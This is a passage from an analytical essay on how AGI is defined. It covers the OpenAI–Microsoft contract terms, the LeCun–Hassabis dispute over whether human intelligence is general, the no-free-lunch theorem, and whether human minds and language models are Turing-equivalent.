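|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
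| Access to OpenAI's models for software developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud service until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The April announcement does not mention AGI, but it describes the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. In September, a reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI with the release of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman supported Willison's reading, answering that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

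Elon Musk claimed in filings for his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI, which could have put them outside Microsoft's licence. But when the case went to trial in 2026, the main question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information.

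OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Our structure* repeats the mission but does not state who would decide that AGI exists.

### Who gains from an unsettled meaning

Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Speaking for himself in an interview, he added, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, also declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Under the charter's definition, they would have had to show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

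Some researchers think this vagueness persists because it is useful. Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions political instruments that direct attention to what a company does well and influence when investors or regulators can demand proof. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that whoever sets the definition also decides when people can say AGI has arrived, which can affect share prices, regulation and research budgets. The Decoder reports an example of a company leaving its definition open. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term", and later set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, saying the company would define what that meant when the time came.

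Under the October 2025 contract terms, a verified AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. An independent panel was a sensible way to handle that conflict. But financial interest does not fully explain OpenAI's behavior, because it did not declare AGI when doing so might have saved it money. Brockman announced the "AGI era" only after the contracts no longer had an AGI trigger, when no panel would examine the claim and neither company would lose any rights because of it.

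The disagreement may also come from the concept of intelligence itself. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as "democracy" and "art" "essentially contested", because competent speakers go on disputing these terms when applying them to something is partly a way of praising it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that intelligence resembles these concepts in several ways. It is a term of approval, it has many components, new cases can change how people understand it, and the rival parties know that it is in dispute. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the parties agree on a clear example of what they are arguing about. If the resemblance is even partial, better machines alone may not end the argument.

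Forecasts of AGI provide some support for this. Sarma and colleagues find that different definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive. But people with similar training also reach very different conclusions from the same definition and data, so some of the disagreement is about the facts.

Having several definitions of AGI is not necessarily a problem. An economist who studies wages can reasonably define AGI by the jobs it can do, while a psychologist who studies learning uses another definition. Fletcher and Khan observe that researchers' definitions vary with the kind of intelligence they are trying to build or understand, and cite Pei Wang's view that a definition is the cornerstone of a research programme.

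This defence works only if people state which definition they are using and keep to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychology and efficient learning. The result was undetermined under the economic definition, because high scores on cognitive tasks do not show that a system can replace workers.

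## Whether human intelligence is itself general

Many definitions of AGI use people as the standard because they seem the obvious example of general intelligence. The usual reason, given in *Learning to Play* (2026), is that people use the same intelligence to cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a film. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, denied that this makes human intelligence general. Demis Hassabis replied with an argument about Turing machines.

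### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, where a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the next four moves can go about 1.5 million ways. A computer can examine them all very quickly, but people lack the speed and memory, so LeCun concluded that people "suck" at chess. He also cited Moravec's paradox, that computers mastered some things people find hard, such as calculus, long before robots could do what any cat can.

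LeCun gave a more detailed argument in an earlier AI Podcast interview with Lex Fridman (*Yann LeCun*). Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Neighbouring points in the image reach neighbouring parts of the visual cortex, where most connections are local. LeCun imagined cutting the optic nerve in infancy and inserting a device that shuffles the signals between fibres in a fixed way. The brain would receive the same information, but LeCun was sure that it would never learn to see as well. If so, the brain's wiring has a built-in assumption that nearby points in an image belong together. Fridman replied that people can still learn in many domains, even if not in every possible one.

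Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) meet this standard because both are "approximate Turing Machines".

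Hassabis acknowledged that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, may not play perfectly, because he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis found it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Neither chess argument shows much about whether human intelligence is general. A program that beats Carlsen shows that people are far from the best possible players, but generality concerns the range of things a system can do, and the program may only be able to play chess. People also invent games that suit them, so their ability to play those games is weak evidence that they can do a wide range of things. The 747 is the work of thousands of people who drew on centuries of earlier knowledge. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the broader point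 that intelligence depends on institutions and on the transmission of knowledge, even when people describe it as a property of an individual.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun developed his position in a paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors the following February. They accept Hassabis's distinction but deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and think it would make little difference if brains were. They argue that people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In their view, even Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

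Hassabis's claim was about what a brain could learn with enough time and memory, so this does not refute it. But it raises a fair doubt about whether the claim matters, since a laptop that runs only a chess program is universal in the same sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One axis separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The other is the range of tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. They then set three requirements for a useful definition:

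- It must be *feasible*, meaning that someone could in principle build a system that meets it.
- It must be *internally consistent*, so a definition that claims generality has to be general in a meaningful way.
- It must be *assessable*, with a clear measure of progress.

They find that every definition they examine fails at least one requirement. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This holds if the shares are equal, but a system could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on. Legg and Hutter's weights on environments shrink in a similar way, and their score does not require success in every environment.

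Goldfeder and colleagues consider definitions that refer to people or to valuable work inconsistent because they cover only some tasks. Their table lists OpenAI's charter definition twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess. The two verdicts are compatible, but the first depends on taking "general" to mean unlimited. Using the term "human-level AI" instead would avoid that objection. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because believing that people are general encourages developers to aim only at imitating them. That is a reason to choose the goal carefully, but it is not evidence about whether human intelligence is general.

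Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. SAI covers a wider range of tasks than most of the definitions they reject, but their charge of inconsistency does not apply to it because they do not call it general. It is less clear how SAI meets their requirement that a definition be assessable, because they leave "useful" undefined and a system's average learning speed depends on which tasks are counted.

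Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. Their main example is AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein structures, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. But a single learner that could adapt to either job would itself be fairly general, even if each finished system was specialised.

Whether a specialised mind is more powerful than a general one depends on how much effort each ability takes to build. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* compares three hypothetical minds that take equal effort to create. Their social, spatial and scientific abilities are 10, 10 and 10 for the first, 20, 20 and 5 for the second, and 100, 5 and 5 for the third. If a mind's power is the product of its abilities, these minds have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised one is the most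 powerful. But if the same effort could produce a mind with 15 in each ability, that generalist would be more powerful than all three, at 3,375. Among real systems, AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, while a general-purpose language model proved the cycle double cover conjecture.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. Under this theorem, no learning method beats another on average over all possible problems. Chollet used the theorem in an earlier essay, quoted by Mind Matters (2018), to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".

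Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C. There are eight such functions. A learner sees the values for A and B, then guesses the value for C. One learner, the copier, guesses that C has the same value as B. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | Copier's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
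| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |

Both learners are right in four cases out of eight. No other rule can do better, because whatever the values for A and B, one of the two remaining functions gives 0 for C and the other gives 1. The score covers only C because including examples the learner has already seen could be misleading, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains. A learner that remembered A and B would average five-sixths across all three inputs while predicting C no better than chance.

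*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that, under the theorem, specialised methods have the same average performance as a general-purpose method that does moderately well on every kind of problem. Specialising helps only if some problems are more common or more important than others, and the theorem assumes that all problems are equally common and important.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since A and B then carry no information about C. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each occur 40 per cent of the time and the other six functions share the remaining 20 per cent equally. The copier is then right about 87 per cent of the time and the contrarian about 13 per cent.

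Wolpert held that anyone who prefers one method must justify the assumption about the world that favours it. He did not claim that all methods do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the equal weighting also needs a justification, and that Wolpert did not provide one.

### A sequence that defeats its learner

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker conclusion that does not depend on equal weighting. Every method that turns data into predictions does badly in some situation where another method does well. For example, given any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the opposite digit. The predictor will be wrong every time, however much data it receives, although a different predictor could get every digit right.

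If a brain is approximately a Turing machine, its predictions follow a program, so there is a computable sequence that it would always predict wrongly. This is a problem for Hassabis's claim that a general system could learn anything computable. A universal machine could run the program that generates this sequence if someone supplied it, but a learner has to find the program from data. Hassabis's argument therefore does not show that a system able to run every program could also learn every program.

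This difficulty is unlikely to arise in practice, because the program that produces such a sequence has to imitate the learner exactly, and a program that did this for a brain would be immensely complicated. The nearest everyday equivalent is an opponent who always guesses a player's next move. Hassabis could make the weaker claim that people can learn an enormous range of computable things, but that would not follow from the brain being a universal machine either.

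### Counting the possible problems

LeCun told Fridman that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of the possible functions that answer yes or no to patterns on a million nerve fibres. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions, because each one can answer yes or no to each of the 2^1,000,000 patterns. LeCun gave the number of patterns as the number of functions.

The argument is easier to follow with inputs of ten bits. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible inputs, and therefore 2^1024 yes/no functions. The number of programs of at most 1,000 bits is

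1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^1000 = 2^1001 − 1

Each program computes at most one of the functions, so fewer than one function in 2^23 (about 8.4 million) has a program that short. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general rule that among all strings of *n* bits, a proportion of no more than 2^(1−*k*) have Kolmogorov complexity of at most *n* − *k*. Setting *n* to 1,024, the length of a full list of answers, and *k* to 24 gives the same bound.

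With slightly more than 1,024 bits, a program could store that list and so compute any of the functions. But for inputs of a hundred bits, the list would need about 10^30 bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. Any physical system can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. This proves that people cannot solve every possible problem, but the same limit applies to every computer and animal, so it does not show that people are unusually specialised.

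Nearly all the missing functions also lack any useful pattern. A typical one has no description much shorter than the full list of its answers, unlike a function that checks whether ten bits contain more ones than zeros, which a short program can compute. A learner can only memorise the list, so a more general mind would find no pattern that someone who cannot learn these functions has missed.

Data from real problems, however, usually have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained neural networks designed for vision on them. These networks rely on local connections, much like those in LeCun's example, but a number's position in these images had no spatial meaning. The networks still learned patterns that Goldblum and colleagues could prove would carry over to new cases. A system with assumptions suited to one domain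 can thus work in others, though perhaps less well than in its own. Goldblum and colleagues think many kinds of real data share a simple structure, so a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations can handle a wide range of them.

LeCun's better argument is that the world may contain structure people cannot perceive. He pointed out that people describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and treat the rest of its molecules' motion as heat, though that motion might have a strong pattern. If the world contains many such patterns, people could be badly limited even on structured problems. This argument does not depend on counting random functions, and the number of possible functions does not show how many such patterns exist.

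A pattern that people miss is evidence of human specialisation only if some other system with similar resources can find it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* observes that people would be hopeless at predicting a complicated Turing machine chosen at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it. Echolocation is a better example in support of LeCun's view, because bats are far better at it than people, despite having much smaller brains.

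### The facts in dispute and the meaning of "general"

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about what "general" means. People are not general if the word means able to solve every possible problem, and Hassabis does not claim that they are. But they clearly are general in the sense used in *Learning to Play*, which is being good at many different things, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can learn a wide range of remarkable skills. No experiment could decide which meaning is correct. Some definitions assume that human intelligence is general. *What General Intelligence Requires*, for instance, defines general intelligence as the capacity to become competent in any domain, given enough time and information, and treats human intelligence as the only known instance.

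How people learn so many things is an empirical question. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that evolution supplied many mechanisms for particular tasks with the view that it supplied mainly a general method of learning, and the brain learns the rest from experience. The two views differ in degree, since even a general method needs some starting assumptions.

The evidence is mixed. In experiments on newborn ferrets, researchers redirected nerves from the eyes to a part of the brain that normally processes sound, and that part became able to process visual signals. This suggests that different brain regions share a flexible way of learning. But the redirected nerves kept enough of their order to form a map of what the animal saw, so the result does not show what would happen if the fibres were shuffled, as in LeCun's example. Some blind people learn to find their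 way by echoes, though not nearly as well as bats.

Modern occupations support Hassabis's view. Another comment on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that people can specialise in chemical engineering or programming, although evolution has produced no creature specialised for either. These jobs are too recent for people to have evolved to do them. But the jobs may still depend on older abilities, such as using tools and language, and people designed the tools and programming languages to suit themselves.

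A more direct test would compare how quickly people learn two sets of unfamiliar tasks with equally complex rules. One set would involve objects, space and goals, as Chollet's puzzles do, and the other would use patterns unlike anything people encounter. Machines without human assumptions could attempt both sets, to check that the strange tasks were not harder in themselves. Similar learning speeds on both sets would suggest that the brain is mainly a general learner. If people learned the strange tasks much more slowly and the machines did not, the result would support LeCun's claim that human learning is narrow in a way people rarely notice.

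## Whether the human mind is Turing-equivalent

Hassabis called human brains "approximate Turing Machines", while Goldfeder and colleagues doubted that they are. The answer depends largely on whether the person has paper, because a person with unlimited paper and time can follow any program that a Turing machine can. A brain alone has finite memory, and researchers disagree about what kind of machine it is.

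### The clerk and the paper

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person calculating in a book of squared paper. The tape corresponds to the paper, and the finite table of rules to the person. Turing kept the table finite because human memory is limited. If there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. Long symbols are also easy to confuse. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so the person has to compare them digit by digit.

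Turing also gave a version of the argument that avoids the vague notion of a "state of mind". In this version, the clerk does one step at each sitting, writes a note explaining how to continue, and then forgets the work. At the next sitting, the clerk reads the note, carries out the next step and writes another note. The symbols on the paper and the latest note record the whole state of the calculation, so a different clerk could take over at every step without changing the result.

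A person with enough paper can therefore act as a universal machine. The smallest instruction tables for such machines have only about two dozen entries, and a patient person could follow one by hand. The practical obstacles are time and mistakes. At one step a second, a billion steps take about 32 years, or 95 years for someone who works eight hours a day. Someone who made one mistake in every million steps would also make about a thousand mistakes over a billion steps.

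The pseudonymous essayist niplav (2024) argues that a person without paper is only a finite automaton, because a brain has no unlimited tape. According to niplav, people who call humans Turing machines often retreat to the claim that a human could run any program with enough time, pens and paper. But a tulip could too, if someone arranged its surroundings so precisely that its growth knocked over the right objects at the right times.

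The comparison is unfair to people in one respect, because a person with paper needs only a new text to run a new program, whereas the tulip's surroundings would do nearly all the computing. But it does illustrate that a system can be universal even if one part of it contributes very little.

### Levels between a finite automaton and a Turing machine

A laptop is also a finite automaton, so calling a brain one explains little about how it works. A more informative question is what a brain could compute if its memory could grow while its organisation stayed the same. Researchers usually answer with the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky devised to classify grammars. Its levels differ in the memory available for intermediate results. Most of the examples below come from *Recursion in programs, thought, and language* (Johnson-Laird, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2021).

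| Machine | Memory for intermediate results | A task it can do, but the machine above it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | – |
| Push-down automaton | One stack, like a pile of plates from which only the top one can be taken | Reverse a list of any length |
| Linear-bounded automaton | Space proportional to the length of the input | Cut a list of any length in half and interleave the halves |
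| Turing machine | Unlimited | Compute Ackermann's function, which grows too fast for the space above |

A finite automaton can perform some operations on lists of any length. For example, it can swap each pair of neighbours, turning *abcdef* into *badcfe*, because it never has to remember more than one letter at a time. A machine with two unlimited stacks is as powerful as a Turing machine, because one stack can hold everything on the tape to the left of the head and the other everything to the right.

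### Where researchers place the mind

Wells, in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, takes Turing's picture of the clerk literally, treating the environment as the tape of a Turing machine and the brain as its control. Newell and other believers in symbol processing had put the whole machine inside the head, while many researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks considered Turing's machine irrelevant. Wells argues that both groups neglected the role of the environment.

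Treating a person's surroundings as a Turing machine's tape works for somebody doing long multiplication on paper, but most surroundings don't stay the same until the person changes them, as a tape does. Spoken words vanish as soon as people hear them, and the weather changes on its own. People can also think with their eyes shut, and Wells needs a further account, based on Turing machines that can describe themselves, to explain how internal representations develop.

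*The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (Trettenbrein, 2016) summarises Gallistel and King's argument that the brain itself must have a read/write memory, in which it can write symbols, retrieve them and carry them to the processes that use them. A finite automaton has no such memory and can register the past only by changing state. Gallistel and King think even insect navigation requires the capabilities of a Turing machine.

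An animal can find its way home by adding up its movements. If an ant walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, its nest is 5 metres away in a straight line. If the ant stays within 100 metres of the nest in each direction and tracks its position to the nearest millimetre, there are about 40 billion possible positions. A machine could record any one of them with 36 two-way switches. A finite automaton could also track the ant's position, using about 40 billion states, one for each position.

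Navigation of this kind therefore doesn't require a Turing machine's unlimited memory. There is still good reason to expect it to use a read/write memory, because 36 switches can represent 40 billion states that would otherwise each need a separate mechanism. The calculation is also simpler than grammar. *On recursion* points out that adding one movement to another only produces another movement, never a nested structure like a sentence's.

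Gallistel and King also doubt that synapses, the connections between neurons, can store symbols. The strength of a synapse depends on several features of past experience, and these cannot be recovered from a single number, just as one cannot tell from a sum of 10 which numbers were added. They suggest looking for stored symbols in molecules inside the cell instead. Trettenbrein cites an experiment on sea-slug neurons in which memories seemed to persist after researchers eliminated the synapses formed during learning. He calls such evidence tentative, and most neuroscientists still regard changes in synapses as the basis of memory.

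In *Toward the quantification of cognition*, Granger (2020) places the unaided human mind well below a Turing machine. Granger considers only abilities that all healthy people and no other animals have, which excludes skills that depend on special training or equipment, such as multiplying two nine-digit numbers on paper. Human brains follow almost exactly the same rules of proportion as other primates' brains, so Granger doubts that people have an organ that other primates lack.

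Granger estimates that the human mind has the computational power of a "nested stack" machine, which lies between the push-down and linear-bounded levels. Such a machine can read items lower in its stack without removing those above, and can start new stacks inside that one. Granger puts other animals no higher than the push-down level, whereas Gallistel and King treat even ants as universal computers.

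Most of the measurements behind Granger's estimate concern language. They are better evidence for the mind's minimum computational power than for its maximum, because a mind with more power than its language requires could still speak that language.

Whatever the level, a brain needs some way to carry out one step after another. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) propose in *The human Turing machine* that each step involves a lot of parallel processing, whose results feed a slow system of rules. Groups of neurons accumulate support for competing rules. The winning rule changes what other neurons perceive or remember, and the next cycle begins.

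*A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated network of this kind. The network could give a variable a value, such as *x* = 5, retrieve the value later and check whether two variables were equal. It used these operations for simple arithmetic and problems about moving blocks. The model makes it plausible that neurons could run a program, but a finite network still has a finite memory, and brains may carry out multi-step computations differently.

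### The railway-siding experiments

Psychologists have also tested what kinds of program people can devise. Johnson-Laird and colleagues review experiments with a railway that has a left track, a right track and a siding. Participants must get the cars of a train from the left track onto the right track in a new order. They can move cars from the left track to the right track or the siding, and from the siding back to the left track, but cars on the right track must stay there.

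The participants were adults and ten-year-olds who knew nothing about programming. In one experiment, twenty children rearranged six-car toy trains by hand. They solved three of the four problems every time and the fourth, reversing the train, 95 per cent of the time, though they usually took more moves than necessary.

People found it harder to describe a procedure without moving the cars, especially one that would work for a train of any length. About nine in ten adults could do this for a reversal. In a study of ten-year-olds, 71 per cent of the procedures for reversing six cars were correct, but only 11 per cent of those for a train of any length were. Success depended more on the length of the shortest program than on the number of moves. Reversing six cars takes twelve moves but has a simple program. People found it harder to write a program that puts all the odd-numbered cars before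 the even-numbered ones, even though that takes only seven moves.

The hardest program was for a faro shuffle, which cuts the train in half and interleaves the halves.

| Move | Left track | Siding | Right track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | abcdef | – | – |
| f to the right track | abcde | – | f |
| d and e to the siding | abc | de | f |
| c to the right track | ab | de | cf |
| d and e back to the left track | abde | – | cf |
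| e to the right track | abd | – | ecf |
| d to the siding | ab | d | ecf |
| b to the right track | a | d | becf |
| d back to the left track | ad | – | becf |
| a and d to the right track | – | – | adbecf |

Car *d* enters the siding twice. A push-down automaton could not do this, because anything that leaves its stack goes straight to the output. Here the left track acts as a second stack, but neither stack needs to hold more cars than the train contains. Johnson-Laird and colleagues therefore conjecture that people's unaided thinking about rearrangements has the power of a linear-bounded automaton. They think this is more than enough for language. Most grammar needs only slightly more power than a push-down automaton has, although sentences such as "Ann, Beth and Cath love Ali, Ben and Cam, respectively" need the power of a linear-bounded automaton, because they pair up names in the same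 way as the shuffle.

The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because a nested-stack machine can also check whether a train has undergone a faro shuffle by reading through the same stored items several times. The results therefore fit Granger's estimate equally well. They also cannot rule out a more powerful mind, because no rearrangement adds cars to the train, so the task never requires more memory than a linear-bounded automaton has.

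It is also unclear how many people could program the shuffle. The review's text describes those who succeeded as a few exceptional individuals, but its table of results gives a success rate of 75 per cent in each of two groups of adults.

One experiment shows how soon people reach the limits of unaided memory. Forty-three Polish adults read programs for rearranging six railway cars and had to work out the results without a railway or paper to help them. They were right 41 per cent of the time for a reversal and 23 per cent for a faro shuffle. This is much better than guessing among the 720 possible orders, but much less reliable than a machine.

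### Following a program and understanding it

Neither Turing's clerk nor Searle in the Chinese room needs insight to follow a program. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand could play excellent moves without knowing that the symbols stood for chess pieces.

The ability to run any program by rote is therefore unlikely to be what makes people intelligent, since a tiny universal machine has it too. People were also intelligent long before anyone invented writing, when they had no practical way to store the intermediate results of a long calculation.

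Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, considers it far from obvious that people can run every program in their heads, because working memory is limited. He adds that even with paper, the algorithms people actually carry out might all be familiar ones or close variants of them.

The railway experiments suggest that people can find it easier to devise a program than to execute one in their heads. Adults devised a correct program for reversing a train about 90 per cent of the time, but those who had to predict such a program's result mentally were right only 41 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the second could not see the railway, but people do not seem especially good at executing programs faithfully.

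Inventing programs is a better candidate for what distinguishes the human mind. In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose that humans are set apart by internal languages for subjects such as mathematics, music and shape, in which they combine a few symbols into compact mental programs that describe complicated patterns. On this hypothesis, someone who hears a tune might remember a short phrase and an instruction to repeat it, instead of every note.

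Following instructions still contributes to intelligence, because it lets people use methods that others invented. A child who learns long multiplication can solve problems that most adults couldn't solve without it. But somebody had to invent the method, and the child has to recognise when to use it.

### What evidence could settle

The mind can almost certainly compute everything a Turing machine can, if unlimited paper counts as part of the mind. To be Turing-equivalent, it must also be unable to compute anything more, but some people argue from Gödel's theorem that it can. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, because a person's answers over a lifetime form a finite list, which a program could store. The answer depends on whether the brain uses physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate.

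Useful evidence about the unaided mind would show how its memory is organised and how it fails. A machine with a single stack can reverse a long list but cannot repeat it in the original order. People usually find it easier to repeat digits forwards than backwards, so a single stack is a poor model of their memory. Psychologists could extend such comparisons by teaching people new tasks from different levels of the hierarchy, matched for length and number of steps. They could also give people a restricted memory aid, such as a pile of cards from which only the top one may be taken, and see which tasks become possible. Neuroscientists could look for the mechanism that Gallistel and King predict, by which neurons write a symbol, find it and read it back.

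None of this would determine what "intelligence" should mean. If the brain turned out to have only a nested stack, people could still do everything they do now, and definitions of AGI based on human abilities or paid work would not change. Few people would conclude that ants were generally intelligent if ant brains turned out to be universal. The result would matter more to Hassabis, whose standard for generality depends on what a system's architecture could in theory learn. If human brains failed that standard, he would have to change it or deny that people are general.

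## Whether language models are Turing-equivalent, and what that shows

Hassabis said that foundation models, like brains, are "approximate Turing Machines". Most language models are transformers, neural networks that combine information from many tokens (words or parts of words) at once. They write by autoregressive decoding: the model produces one token, software adds it to the end of the text, and the model reads the longer text to produce the next. But a model can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, its context window. Without external storage, it is a finite automaton, like a brain without paper. The automaton has an enormous number of states, since even a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^5,000 different texts. Researchers who argue that language models are Turing-equivalent therefore either assume a network without fixed limits or give an ordinary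 one extra storage for text.

### Early proofs and the first experiment

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave an early proof that transformers are Turing-complete, but it assumed that the network could calculate with unlimited precision. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) explains that proofs of this kind typically use the extra digits to store data such as stacks. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape. The number 0.352, for example, could represent a stack holding 3, 5 and 2, with 3 on top. To add a 7, the network divides by 10 and adds 0.7, which gives 0.7352. A network that keeps only three decimal places would lose the 2.

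Most of these proofs also assume that the window grows with the text. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a real model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so the proofs describe a family of ever larger transformers, one for each length of text. They compare this family to logic circuits, which each take a fixed number of inputs. A series of ever larger circuits can match a Turing machine, though no single circuit is universal. In their view, the proofs help work out how large a transformer must be for a given task, but do not establish that any single transformer is Turing-complete.

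Schuurmans instead took an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and connected it to an external memory to simulate U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. At each step, a short program inserted the symbol under the machine's head into the current prompt and passed the prompt to the model. The model's reply gave the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next prompt to use, and the program updated the memory. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there were 29 cases to check, and the model got all of them right.

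Each prompt usually contained both possible replies, and the model only had to choose between them according to whether the symbol was a 1. Even so, some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers from prompts with an "else" clause. The surrounding program stored the memory and kept track of the head's position. Schuurmans limited the program to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so that the universality would not come from the program alone.

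### Decoding as a Lag system

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses the text itself as memory, so the model needs no separate one. When a text is longer than the model's context window, ordinary decoding ignores the beginning. In the paper's version, the model reads from the beginning, software adds the model's output to the end of the text, and the window moves forward one place. The window eventually reaches that output, so the model can read what it wrote earlier.

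This method is the same as ordinary decoding if the text fits in the window, but it is an unusual way to use a language model if the text is longer. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), who introduced the method in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, acknowledge that it might seem peculiar, because developers train models to predict the token that comes straight after the window, not one that belongs at the end of a much longer text.

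The method works like a Lag system, a relative of Post's tag systems that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, adds the output of the matching rule to the end, and deletes only one symbol, whereas a tag system reads only the first symbol and deletes several. The method's rules read two symbols.

To simulate a Turing machine, a Lag system has to keep track of the machine's head and move it in both directions. Suppose the string is *a b c\* d*, where the star marks the head. Three kinds of rule move the star one place to the left:

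- If neither of the first two symbols has a star, add the first one to the end unchanged.
- If the second has a star, add the first one with a star.
- If the first has a star, add it without one.

| Step | String | First two symbols | Added to the end | String after deleting the first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c\* d | a b | a | b c\* d a |
| 2 | b c\* d a | b c\* | b\* | c\* d a b\* |
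| 3 | c\* d a b\* | c\* d | c | d a b\* c |

The string has rotated, as if its ends were joined in a circle, and the star has moved from *c* to *b*.

Moving the head to the right takes many more steps, because a rule can read the second symbol but can change only the first. The star therefore has to travel left around the whole circle, while other marks record where it started and when it has arrived. In the 2024 construction, a string of *n* symbols needs 2*n* steps to simulate one leftward move of the Turing machine and usually *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* steps to simulate one rightward move. With 100 symbols, a leftward move takes 200 steps and a rightward move usually takes 980,400.

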